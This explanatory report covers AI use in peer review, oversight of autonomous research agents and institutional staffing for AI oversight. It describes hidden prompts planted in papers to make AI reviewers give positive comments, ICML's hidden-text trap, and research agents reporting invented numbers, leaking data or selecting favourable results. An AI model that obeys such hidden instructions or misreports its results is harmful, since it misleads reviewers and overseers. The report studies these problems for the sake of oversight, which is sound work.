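*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record number of submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions might have grown faster without the cap, so one month's figures cannot show whether the cap works.

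The cap of two papers a month applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so co-authors can get round it by taking turns. The astrophysicist who writes the blog telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. Five colleagues who write everything together can still submit ten papers a month, while someone who works alone is limited to two. 闻乐 (2026) notes that a rejected paper still counts towards the limit.

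The main argument for the cap is that it shares moderators' time more fairly. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many poor papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. September's submissions also produced almost 9,000 requests for support. The cap may ease these problems, but it doesn't help moderators recognise a bad paper, and an author can still submit two papers a month without checking either.

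Some authors divide one study into several thin papers, which AI makes easier. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took steps against such "thinly sliced contributions" in 2026. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year since September 2025, and it refuses applications that AI has substantially written.

### What reviewers may delegate

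More papers mean more work for reviewers, which gives them a reason to use AI themselves. The rules on this differ widely, and ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 has two versions. Under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors can require their reviewers to follow the stricter version, Policy A, but must then be willing to follow it when they review.

| Who sets the rule | What a reviewer may use AI for | What a reviewer must not do |
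|---|---|---|
| European Commission (advice only) | Looking up background or a concept | Have AI explain the paper's main points, assess it or draft the report |
| ICML, Policy A | Nothing | Use a language model at all |
| ICML, Policy B | Understanding the paper and polishing the review, with a tool that keeps the paper private | Have AI judge the paper or write the review |
| ICLR | Help with the review, if the reviewer discloses it | Submit false or misleading claims |
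| ICMJE | Whatever the journal permits | Upload a manuscript if the tool may not keep it confidential |
| NIH | Nothing that involves analysing an application | Use generative AI to write a critique |

The strict rules protect the confidentiality of unpublished work and the reviewer's own judgement. A private system run by the university could largely preserve confidentiality, but it would not protect the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who starts from an AI summary may anchor on it and miss what it leaves out. This is probably the best reason for the Commission's caution about using AI even to understand a paper. But a reviewer working outside her first language may understand the paper better with AI's help, and Policy B allows for that.

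Many reviewers already use AI. AI Productivity, a technology site, cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which more than half of researchers said they had used it in peer review. The site also cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. The estimate is more worrying because the survey covers any use, including harmless help with grammar, but it relies on an AI detector rather than admissions by reviewers.

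ICML found a more direct way to identify reviewers who broke their promises. The organisers hid text in each paper's PDF, invisible to a person but readable by a language model, instructing the model to include two particular phrases in its review. If a reviewer under Policy A uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer, her review would contain those phrases. People then checked the matches by hand.

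ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 "reciprocal" reviewers had broken rules on AI that they had explicitly agreed to. Reciprocal reviewers review in return for having a paper of their own considered, and the rejected papers were theirs. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to do this however good the paper is. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong also had their papers rejected, which may lead them to take more interest in how their colleagues review.

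The 398 are a minimum, because the trap could not catch anyone who retyped the AI's points in their own words. It will also work less well now that reviewers know about it. But it had one great advantage over a detector: an innocent reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both phrases by chance.

Authors can use the same trick to cheat. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, some of which told AI reviewers to give only positive comments. The European Commission added advice on hidden prompts, mainly for funders, to the third version of its guidelines. It advises funders to be aware that applications may contain invisible text or metadata meant to sway an AI tool, to ban the practice where relevant, and to build safeguards into the computer systems that process applications.

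A simple safeguard is to extract all the text from a file and compare it with what a person sees on the page. White text on a white background will appear in the extracted text but not on the page. The Commission also says that AI should have no role in assessing the scientific content of proposals. Hidden prompts pose less risk to a funder that follows this advice, but they could still affect a tool that summarises applications or suggests reviewers.

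AI can help with reviewing without replacing the reviewer's judgement. Lotz and Wenzel mention that ICLR offers authors an AI review when they submit, and lets them decide what to do with it. An author who learns about a missing control or a wrong reference this way can fix the problem before a human reviewer reads the paper. A reviewer whose journal permits AI can protect her judgement by writing down her main criticisms and a provisional recommendation before using it, as in parallel marking. She should keep those notes, and tell the editor which tool she used and which points in her report came from it.

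## Overseeing AI agents that carry out research

A researcher who asks AI to search the literature or write a script still decides what to do next. A research agent makes most of those decisions itself, from choosing an idea to writing the paper, and the researcher may see only the result. She then has to check work she didn't watch while the agent starts another study.

### From question to paper

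The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced one of the best-known research agents, the AI Scientist, in 2024. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) divides its work into four stages:

1. A language model proposes ideas, based on a description of the problem and some starting code.
2. The system writes and runs programs to test each idea, and revises them in response to the results.
3. It analyses the results and draws figures and tables.
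4. It writes a complete paper, with references.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the system. They asked it to make recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, use less energy. They had expected to give it only a prompt, but they also had to supply working code in a special format and two example ideas. People had therefore made several important choices before the agent began.

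The agent proposed ten more ideas. It checked whether each was new by running keyword searches of a database of papers. It labelled all twelve ideas as new, including the two examples, although several were well known. It then had up to five attempts to change the code for each idea. Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers of six to eight pages, which cost about $6 each in language model fees and required about three and a half hours of human work.

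### Faults that show only in the code and the records

A careful reader could have spotted some of the faults in these papers. They had a median of five references, mostly old, and one section consisted of the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Other faults were harder to find. One experiment examined a way to test a model with less computation, by repeating the test fewer times than the standard method does. The agent was supposed to try two, three, four and five repetitions, but its code used two throughout and did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The method with fewer repetitions appeared more accurate than the standard one, which is impossible by design. An expert might have been suspicious, but would have needed the code to find out what had happened.

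Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The AI Scientist's own reviewing tool recommended rejecting all seven but missed the most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejections were weak evidence that a paper was bad.

Beel and colleagues used one topic, one small dataset and a language model from May 2024. Current agents are much better at getting code to run, so fewer experiments should fail, but the number that run and give a wrong answer may not drop.

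Luo and colleagues later audited two open-source AI scientist systems for faults of this kind. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) reports that the audit found four, all easy to overlook in the finished paper. The auditors needed the code and the logs of the whole process to find them. The last column lists places where an overseer could look.

| Fault | Why the result looks better than it is | Where to look |
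|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable tests | The agent reports the datasets on which its method does well | The list of datasets it considered |
| Data leakage | The agent tests a model on data that the model has already learned from | The code that divides the data |
| Misusing a measure | The reported score doesn't answer the question | The original plan and the scoring code |
| Selecting results afterwards | The agent tries many versions and reports the best | The record of every run, including abandoned ones |

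Reporting only the successful version of a method can mislead even a reader who checks all the published code. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a method that does nothing, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the agent publishes the code for a successful version and deletes the others, another researcher can run that code and get the same misleading result.

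Many developers do not release the records needed to detect this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, most built on language models. Of these, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. (A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices.) Only 38% had a reported method for checking that an idea was new, although the people classifying the systems agreed less often about this than about which files were public.

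AI can help read these records. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI chooses experiments, used an AI auditor to search the full logs of every run for scores that models had obtained by breaking the rules. The researchers then checked everything it flagged by hand. The most common violation was training on data reserved for measuring progress, but the auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the strongest models. Checking the flagged runs cannot reveal violations that the auditor missed, so a person should also read some of the runs it cleared.

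### How quickly output outgrows checking

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) reports that a research agent called FARS began a run in February 2026 that lasted more than 417 hours and produced over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. If an expert needs eight hours to check a paper along with its code and logs, checking 166 papers would take her 33 working weeks. Keeping up with the agent would take about 13 full-time experts.

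Mo expects the gap to grow quickly. The length of task that agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. She calculates that if people's capacity to check work stays the same, the gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 in five years. This assumes that a task twice as long takes twice as much checking, which is often untrue. An agent might spend a month searching for a molecule that a laboratory can test in a day. But the calculation also leaves out possible growth in the number of agents, and the FARS figures show that output can already exceed what a department could read.

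Proposals for oversight therefore have to be judged partly by how much expert time each additional study requires.

### Approving steps before they happen

Mo proposes checkpoints at which an agent has to stop for human review. It might stop when it moves from exploring ideas to testing one, when its confidence falls, when it has used a set amount of computing, or when a result looks unusual. The limit on computing is probably the easiest to enforce, because it doesn't depend on the agent recognising that something is wrong.

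Checkpoints save time only if they are far enough apart. If an agent runs 1,000 computer experiments overnight and a researcher takes two minutes to approve each one, she needs 33 hours. If she instead takes 20 minutes to review the plan and the results so far after every 100 experiments, she needs a little over three hours. The agent may run 100 experiments on a bad idea, but that wastes only computing time.

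In a physical laboratory, a bad step can destroy a sample or injure someone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that AI could connect scientific reasoning "directly to dangerous physical actions". It describes self-driving laboratories, in which the results of one experiment determine the next. A researcher can't review the whole series in advance, so she has to approve limits instead, as in the oxidant screen described earlier. Any step within those limits that could cause serious harm should have its own approval.

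Approval is also more likely to keep pace in a laboratory, because the equipment limits how many experiments can run. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of generating ideas to approach zero while physical tests remain expensive. If an agent proposes 1,000 reactions and the laboratory can run ten a week, a chemist has time to read ten protocols properly but not to decide which ten of the 1,000 deserve testing. The agent will probably make that choice unless she narrows the question first.

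### Recording who or what did each thing

An AI agent's explanation of a strange decision may not match how it reached its result, and unlike a human collaborator, the agent has no reputation to lose if the explanation is false. Mo therefore wants research software to automatically record the prompts and outputs, the model's version and settings, and the link between each conclusion and its data as the work happens. If someone later corrects the data, the software can flag every result that depends on it for review. Beel and colleagues also ask for records of intermediate versions of the code and abandoned runs.

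Keeping records of automated research predates language models. Ding and colleagues point out that Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, was part of a tradition of recording hypotheses and their origins in a form computers could read. Today's logs will be much longer, and Mo acknowledges that they need storage and can expose sensitive data.

Automatic records take the researcher little time to keep, however much the agent does, but a lot of time to read. Their main advantage is that she can search them. For example, she could find every run that used the test data before the final evaluation, or count the versions the agent tried before choosing one. If the logs have a consistent structure, a script could do either for 166 studies in minutes. The system running the agent should write the logs, and the agent should not be able to change them.

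The record should also name a person for each part of the agent's work, as Mo recommends. A reviewer who reads "AI wrote the analysis code, and Dr Patel checked how it divided the data" knows whom to ask and can see whether anybody checked the rest.

### Surveying many outputs at once

Mo suggests three levels of checking. Computers would run simple checks on everything, people would inspect a random sample and anything flagged, and important claims would get a full review. For the 166 FARS papers, a random 10% plus 20 flagged papers would be about 37 papers. At eight hours each, one expert could check them in a little over seven weeks, compared with 33 weeks for all 166.

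The random part of that sample would almost certainly include a fault that affects one paper in five, but it would have about a 70% chance of missing one that affects one paper in fifty. It would also leave 129 papers that no person had checked, and the institution should not publish those as findings.

Pal and Mueller built AIMC, a tool that helps people decide where to look. They tried it on the first 103 FARS papers. It maps the papers by subject, colours them by review score and shows which weaknesses tend to occur together. A language model extracted these weaknesses from written reviews, and people checked and standardised them. Weak comparisons with other methods, missing related work and poor statistics were more common in the low-scoring papers.

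This could save a lot of time, because someone who finds the same weakness in 40 papers can have the developer correct the agent once. But AIMC works from the papers, their reviews and their scores, so it would probably miss a fault that shows only in the code, such as the experiment that never changed its number of repetitions. The scores also came from an automated reviewing service, and about three-quarters fell between 5 and 6, so they do little to distinguish the papers. Pal and Mueller say that AIMC does not validate scientific claims. An expert who uses it still needs to check the code of some papers that look fine on the map.

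### Dividing the responsibility

Several parties make decisions that affect whether people can check a research agent, and each should be responsible for those it makes. The division below is one reasonable way to assign that responsibility.

| Who | Should answer for | Cannot reasonably answer for alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Complete logs, a working stop control, a list of known faults | Whether a particular finding is true |
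| University or company | Which equipment the agent can control, and how much expert time is available | Mistakes in one analysis |
| Lead researcher | The question, the method and every claim she publishes | Faults that the developer's logs leave out |

This division doesn't create more time for checking. A lead researcher who puts her name to 166 papers in 17 days has accepted responsibility for work she cannot have examined, and will take the blame for it, much like the operators Elish described. The most direct remedy is to limit what the agent produces. The institution could let it start a new study only after someone has checked the last one, or let it explore freely but publish only what a named person has reviewed. arXiv's cap on submissions is similar, but a limit inside the laboratory would apply before anyone outside had to read the papers.

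Such a limit may leave some correct and useful results unpublished. It makes less sense in fields where a computer can do the checking.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. It works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and its accuracy doesn't decline as it checks more work.

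Two projects in 2026 showed how much AI agents can achieve under human direction. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's own account, reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages and would take 1,500 hours to read at ten pages an hour. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom's account, reports that dozens of agents directed by its staff finished in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

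People still have to confirm that the computer has proved the intended statement. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that statement with the formal version in minutes, then check that the proof adds no assumptions. She doesn't have to inspect the advanced ideas used within the proof, because a badly defined idea there cannot make the computer accept a false conclusion.

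The classification needs more care because its statement uses many more definitions. A group is a mathematical structure that often describes symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. A simple group has no "normal" subgroups except itself and the trivial one. If the formal definition omitted the word "normal", only the most elementary family would qualify, and the computer would correctly accept a very short proof of a much weaker theorem. Experts therefore have to check the definition of a simple group and of every family and exception on the list, which takes skill but far less time than reading the proof's 15,000 pages.

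### Why most sciences have no such checker

Some other fields have a partial substitute. An agent that designs a faster algorithm can run it and measure the time. Ding and colleagues mention FunSearch, which produced new mathematical results by having a language model propose programs and a separate program score them. However, a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include.

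In most sciences, no formal rule determines whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose an agent reports that a new programme improves children's reading. A computer can confirm that the code produces the reported average, but not that the test measured reading well or that the children in the programme were similar at the start to those they were compared with. To judge whether the groups were similar, somebody has to know how the schools chose the pupils.

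Tomašev and colleagues explain that past observational data can show that two things occur together, but usually not that one causes the other. Simulations let an agent change one thing at a time, but they are approximations, and agents are good at finding solutions that work only because of a flaw in the simulation. Past data and simulations can rule out weak ideas before an experiment, but they cannot replace it.

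Physical experiments provide a stronger check, but people can still misread the results. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny raised doubts about how the lab had identified them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. An overseer who sees only the agent's summary of such evidence is unlikely to notice if the agent has misread it.

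Asking another AI to judge an agent's work is cheaper but less reliable. When GPT-4 evaluated the work of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, it could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones. Newer models would probably do better, but their judgments would still need testing against experiments.

Few systems have an external check built into their work. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that fed results back into further work without human help. Only one had outside validation during that cycle, and it predates language-model agents.

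### What human judgement still adds

People used to have a clear advantage in deciding which experiment to run next. On the TasteVal test, the best AI now does this more efficiently than experts.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. Each model or expert proposed experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out, so programming skill made little difference. Compared with the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

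Since December 2025, this measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months. A laboratory that requires an expert to approve each small computer experiment may therefore already be slowing the work without improving it, at least on problems like these.

The problems were easier to oversee than most research, because the agents could see a quick and accurate score for each attempt. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models. The models' efficiency fell by at least half, though with so few tasks this could be due to chance. The experts did not try this harder version, so nobody knows how much their efficiency would have fallen.

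The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An overseer can correct this without reading every log by requiring the agent to repeat any important experiment several times and report the spread of the results.

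Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no genuinely invented component in any of them. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it sounds. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a standard one, and 8% modified one.

### Choosing the question

TasteVal did not test whether AI can choose problems worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This suggests that a lead researcher should spend more time choosing the question and less on the details of the design.

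*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of computing wrote in 2026. AI was fairly good at identifying the directions a field was taking, but much worse at turning them into specific approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI marked the AI ones down most on their chance of success. The proposals least like any human paper did worst, so they were probably not brilliant ideas that people had overlooked, although experts may undervalue unfamiliar work.

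The two studies covered different fields and measured different things, so they don't settle which part of planning people should keep. A research group could test this in its own field by having colleagues compare the agent's proposals with the group's own, without knowing which are which.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that AI also does poorly at judging research proposals. They had AI write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The test contains 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the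 test and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Becoming better at running experiments does not seem to have made models agree more with experts about which proposals are good.

The human figure should also be treated with some caution. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion. After it, agreement rose to 68% for judgements they felt strongly about, and reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues limited the comparison to pairs with a large difference in score. On an ordinary pair, one expert's opinion might predict another's little better than chance.

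TASTE also measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal succeeds, so a model that judged proposals better than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Still, the rise in agreement after discussion suggests that if a group has time for only one careful human decision about an agent's project, two people should score the proposal separately and then talk it over before the agent starts.

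### When AI does AI research

AI companies face these problems in their own research and have a strong incentive to automate it. Progress is fastest where success can be measured numerically. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten measurable faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that companies can delegate this kind of work because anyone can check the score, but people still have to decide which scores are worth improving. A model could do better on a test of deception and still deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover.

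Ordinary office work can be harder to delegate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

People also remain heavily involved in AI research at Google DeepMind. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of this research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

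That figure measures how often people take part, not how well they oversee the work. A programmer who tells an agent to "fix the failing test" has steered the change, even if she never reads the code.

The company's position also seems to be shifting. In late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is compatible with people still guiding most changes, but it is hard to reconcile with the October finding of no significant acceleration, unless much changed in a few weeks or the two statements rest on different measures of progress.

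*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes an international call by scientists for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A company would have to decide which changes such a rule covers. If the company required approval for every line of code, people would soon approve changes without reading them. It could instead require a careful decision on the few changes that most affect the next model, such as what data it learns from, what behaviour its training rewards, and which tests it must pass before release.

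## Staffing, training and buying: what the institution must provide

If a rule requires a person to approve certain decisions, that person needs paid time to do it, enough knowledge to say no, and a control that works. The institution has to provide most of this, since a lecturer can't cut her own teaching load and a laboratory technician can't renegotiate a software contract. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will make some of it a legal duty for high-risk systems, but overseers need it even where the law doesn't require it.

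| What the institution provides | In practice | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A named overseer and a deputy | One name for each tool, which all its users know | Each colleague assumes that another is checking |
| Paid time | Hours in the workload plan | Staff skim, or check in the evenings until they give up |
| Subject knowledge | Someone who could do the task without AI | Well-written mistakes get through |
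| Training | Practice with the tool and examples of its errors | Staff can produce a lesson plan but don't know where it is likely to be wrong |
| Authority | The right to reject any output and to pause the tool | The overseer sees the error and cannot prevent its effects |
| Records | The AI's output, the person's changes and the model's version | Nobody can find out which students a fault affected |
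| A route for reporting faults | A button or address that takes a minute to use | Teachers in different classrooms keep correcting the same fault |
| Someone who acts on reports | A manager who can change the settings or press the supplier | Staff stop reporting |

The authority to pause an AI tool is one of the less expensive things an institution must provide. A school can let any teacher pause a tool and have a manager decide by the next day whether to restart it. Without such a rule, a tutor might notice at 4 p.m. on a Friday that a chatbot is giving nursing students a wrong dose calculation, when the only person who can switch it off is away until 9 a.m. on Monday. A chatbot that handles 400 conversations a day would have more than 1,000 before then.

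Subject knowledge takes much longer to supply. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. One experienced science teacher twice tried to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help, and both lessons failed. The lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. More checking time would not have helped much, because the teacher did not yet know what a good explanation looked like. An institution where nobody knows the subject has to hire or borrow someone who does, or avoid using the tool for that task.

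### A staffing budget

Take a university chatbot that has 12,000 conversations a month. Staff read a random 5% of them (600) and a further 1% (120) that the software or a student has flagged. At four minutes each, the 720 reviews take 48 hours a month. In general,

hours = conversations × (random share + flagged share) × minutes per review / 60

All these inputs are assumptions, so a university should time a few dozen of its own reviews before relying on the result. The next table varies only the random sample. Its last column gives the chance that the sample contains no example of a fault that affects 60 conversations a month, or one in 200.

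| Random sample | Reviews, including 120 flagged | Hours a month | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240 | 16 | 55% |
| 2% | 360 | 24 | 30% |
| 5% | 720 | 48 | 5% |
| 10% | 1,320 | 88 | 0.2% |
| Every conversation | 12,000 | 800 | 0% |

Each extra percentage point adds eight hours. Raising the sample from 1% to 5% costs 32 hours and makes it very likely that a reviewer will see the fault at least once. Going from 5% to 10% costs another 40 hours and adds little for a fault this common. (The chance of missing it is (1 − sampling rate)^60, and the calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the fault when they read it.)

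Reviewing a larger sample of conversations is a poor way to find rare dangers. If a fault affects only six conversations a month, a 5% sample misses it 74% of the time and a 10% sample 53% of the time. A university worried about a chatbot mishandling a suicidal student needs good automatic alerts and limits on what the chatbot discusses, because it can't rely on chance to find such cases.

A small college would need to review more than 5% of its conversations. If it had 1,200 conversations a month and the same fault in one of every 200, six would be faulty, and reading 5% would leave a 74% chance of missing them all. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have to read about 39% of its conversations, which takes 31 hours a month. Colleges that use the same chatbot with the same settings would do better to share reviewers and findings.

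The 48 hours cover only the reading. If reviewers find a problem in one review in ten, and each problem takes 20 minutes to write up and pursue, that adds 24 hours. The tutors at Saarland University found reviewing tedious, so a limit of three hours a week for each person seems sensible, which means the university needs four reviewers. If they meet for an hour each week to agree on what counts as a fault, that adds another 16 hours in a four-week month. The total is 88 hours a month, more than half of a full-time post.

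The university doesn't fully control this figure. If the supplier makes its alerts more sensitive and the flagged share rises from 1% to 4%, reviewers need another 24 hours a month. Students' use of the chatbot will also peak just before exams, when the same staff have marking to do.

Some of the time for checking AI output could come from what AI saves elsewhere. In a Gallup poll reported in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026), 59% of American school educators had used AI in the previous year, and 64% of those said it had freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. A school that has already relied on the expected saving to justify larger classes cannot also use those hours for checking.

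### Who should check what

Institutions use staff time better if the person best placed to do each check does it. Farooq and colleagues found that teachers tended to give work to AI when they could check the result against an outside source, such as a textbook or mark scheme, and knew enough to do so. Nine of the 13 teachers accepted AI drafts of lesson plans or substantial help with them. None accepted an AI draft of the lesson's objectives, which they used as the standard for judging the rest of the plan. Eleven did not use AI to encourage or comfort students.

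Farooq and colleagues therefore advise schools to match the review to the kind of standard.

| Standard for judging the work | Example | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|
| A written one, such as a textbook or answer key | A question paper on a set chapter | The teacher who uses it |
| Knowledge of a particular student | Encouragement, or a message to parents | The teacher who knows the student |
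| Goals that the teacher sets | A term's learning objectives | A coordinator or head of subject |

The check in the first row is quick but can find many errors. A computer science teacher at a government school had AI write a twelve-question paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI to write papers but checked each one. A college vice-principal whose staff had a similar problem banned teachers from using ChatGPT, but they continued to use it informally, so the college could not supervise that use. A rule that teachers must compare every question with the textbook would have addressed the mismatch.

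The advice accounts for how easy a check is but not for how much harm an error would do. A teacher may also be able to check a final exam against a textbook, but a bad question affects every candidate, so a second teacher should read the exam. Schools should use this scheme together with a risk assessment.

A written standard also doesn't guarantee that teachers will accept the tool. Several government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes that had answer keys, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. A school should ask its staff whether they would accept a marking system before it pays for one.

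Farooq and colleagues also want education departments to count as workload the time teachers spend comparing AI output with the textbook and revising feedback. One mathematics teacher had classes of 50 to 70 pupils and had lost a month of lessons to polio campaigns, elections and exam duty. The teacher expected colleagues with such a backlog to stop thinking about how AI might affect their work: "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive." Support for using AI was a strong theme in the interviews with four of the five private-school teachers but none of the six government-school teachers, who generally had larger classes.

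These are 13 teachers' accounts of what they do or would do. The researchers did not watch them work or measure how many errors they found, and nobody has yet tested the advice. Pakistan's schools depend heavily on set textbooks and exams, so teachers elsewhere may have fewer written standards to check against.

Estimating the time needed to check AI output is simple enough to try. A teacher who has AI write four twelve-question papers a term, and spends three minutes comparing each question with the textbook, needs 144 minutes a term. If her school's workload plan includes time for lesson preparation, it can add two and a half hours a term for checking.

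### Training

More American teachers are getting some training in AI. In October 2024, almost 60% told the EdWeek Research Center that they had received none. A year later, 50% had attended at least one session, according to a survey of 693 educators described in *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast* (Langreo, 2025). By early 2026, the share with no training had fallen to 42% in a survey that included 651 teachers. Only 22% had attended several sessions and 9% were receiving continuing training, according to *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026). In November, *Teachers Pinpoint What's Missing in Professional Development About AI* (Langreo, 2026) reported that most educators had received some training.

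A single training session may do little for oversight, and much of the training is about saving time. Heubeck describes a Connecticut high school whose leaders began by showing teachers how to use AI to plan lessons, arrange schedules and write to parents. The principal found it harder to move on to using AI in teaching. Nucci (2026), in *What Teachers Want From Generative AI Professional Learning*, draws on interviews with more than 60 educators and describes the training as sporadic and disconnected from schools' teaching priorities.

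England's free materials are closer to what an overseer needs. The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), which the department recommends to all school and college staff, covers risks involving child safety, ethics, data and intellectual property, and how to reduce them. A school still has to add training in its own subjects. For example, it could give its history teachers ten AI answers about the period they teach, tell them that some are wrong, and spend an hour on the mistakes they missed.

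Staff may feel ready to oversee AI before they are. In *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a Morning Consult survey commissioned by IBM, 83% of 1,019 American educators said in July 2026 that they felt prepared to teach AI literacy. Explaining AI to a class is a different skill from finding errors in AI marking, so a school can't treat this confidence as evidence that its staff can oversee AI.

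The same caution applies to universities that hire students as reviewers. *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (Hasan and Mostafa, 2026) surveyed 119 students and 14 staff at one American university. Only about 41% of the students felt confident explaining an AI tool's output, although most used such tools. The staff rated their own proficiency as limited, but the group is too small to tell us much.

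Poorer districts have been slower to offer training. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts and 39% of high-poverty ones provided AI training for teachers, according to research by RAND, a policy institute, cited by the news site K-12 Dive. K-12 Dive also reports that nearly all the district leaders said attendance was optional, so we can infer little from these figures about how many teachers took the training. An institution that appoints someone to oversee AI should require the training and pay them to attend.

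### Whether staff know the rules

An overseer also has to know what the institution allows. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public-school teachers, conducted in February and March 2026, about ten uses of AI. It found that 18% had received formal guidance on at least one of these uses, 48% had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had received none. On grading and feedback, 58% had no guidance. Even among teachers who had some guidance on grading, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged using AI.

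School districts' technology leaders give a more positive account. CoSN, an association for these leaders, surveyed them in 607 districts that same winter for *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), and 79% said their district had AI guidelines, up from 57% a year earlier.

Both surveys could be right. Many of the guidelines may cover what students can do, or acceptable use of computers in general, and so give teachers no help with marking. The surveys also count different things, since CoSN gets one answer from each district, whether it has 50 teachers or 5,000. But some of the gap probably comes from failing to tell teachers about rules that exist, or to write rules they can follow. According to Stanford's AI Index, about half of American middle and high schools have an AI policy, and only 6% of the teachers in those schools call it clear (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Only 6% of teachers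 say their school’s AI policy is clear*).

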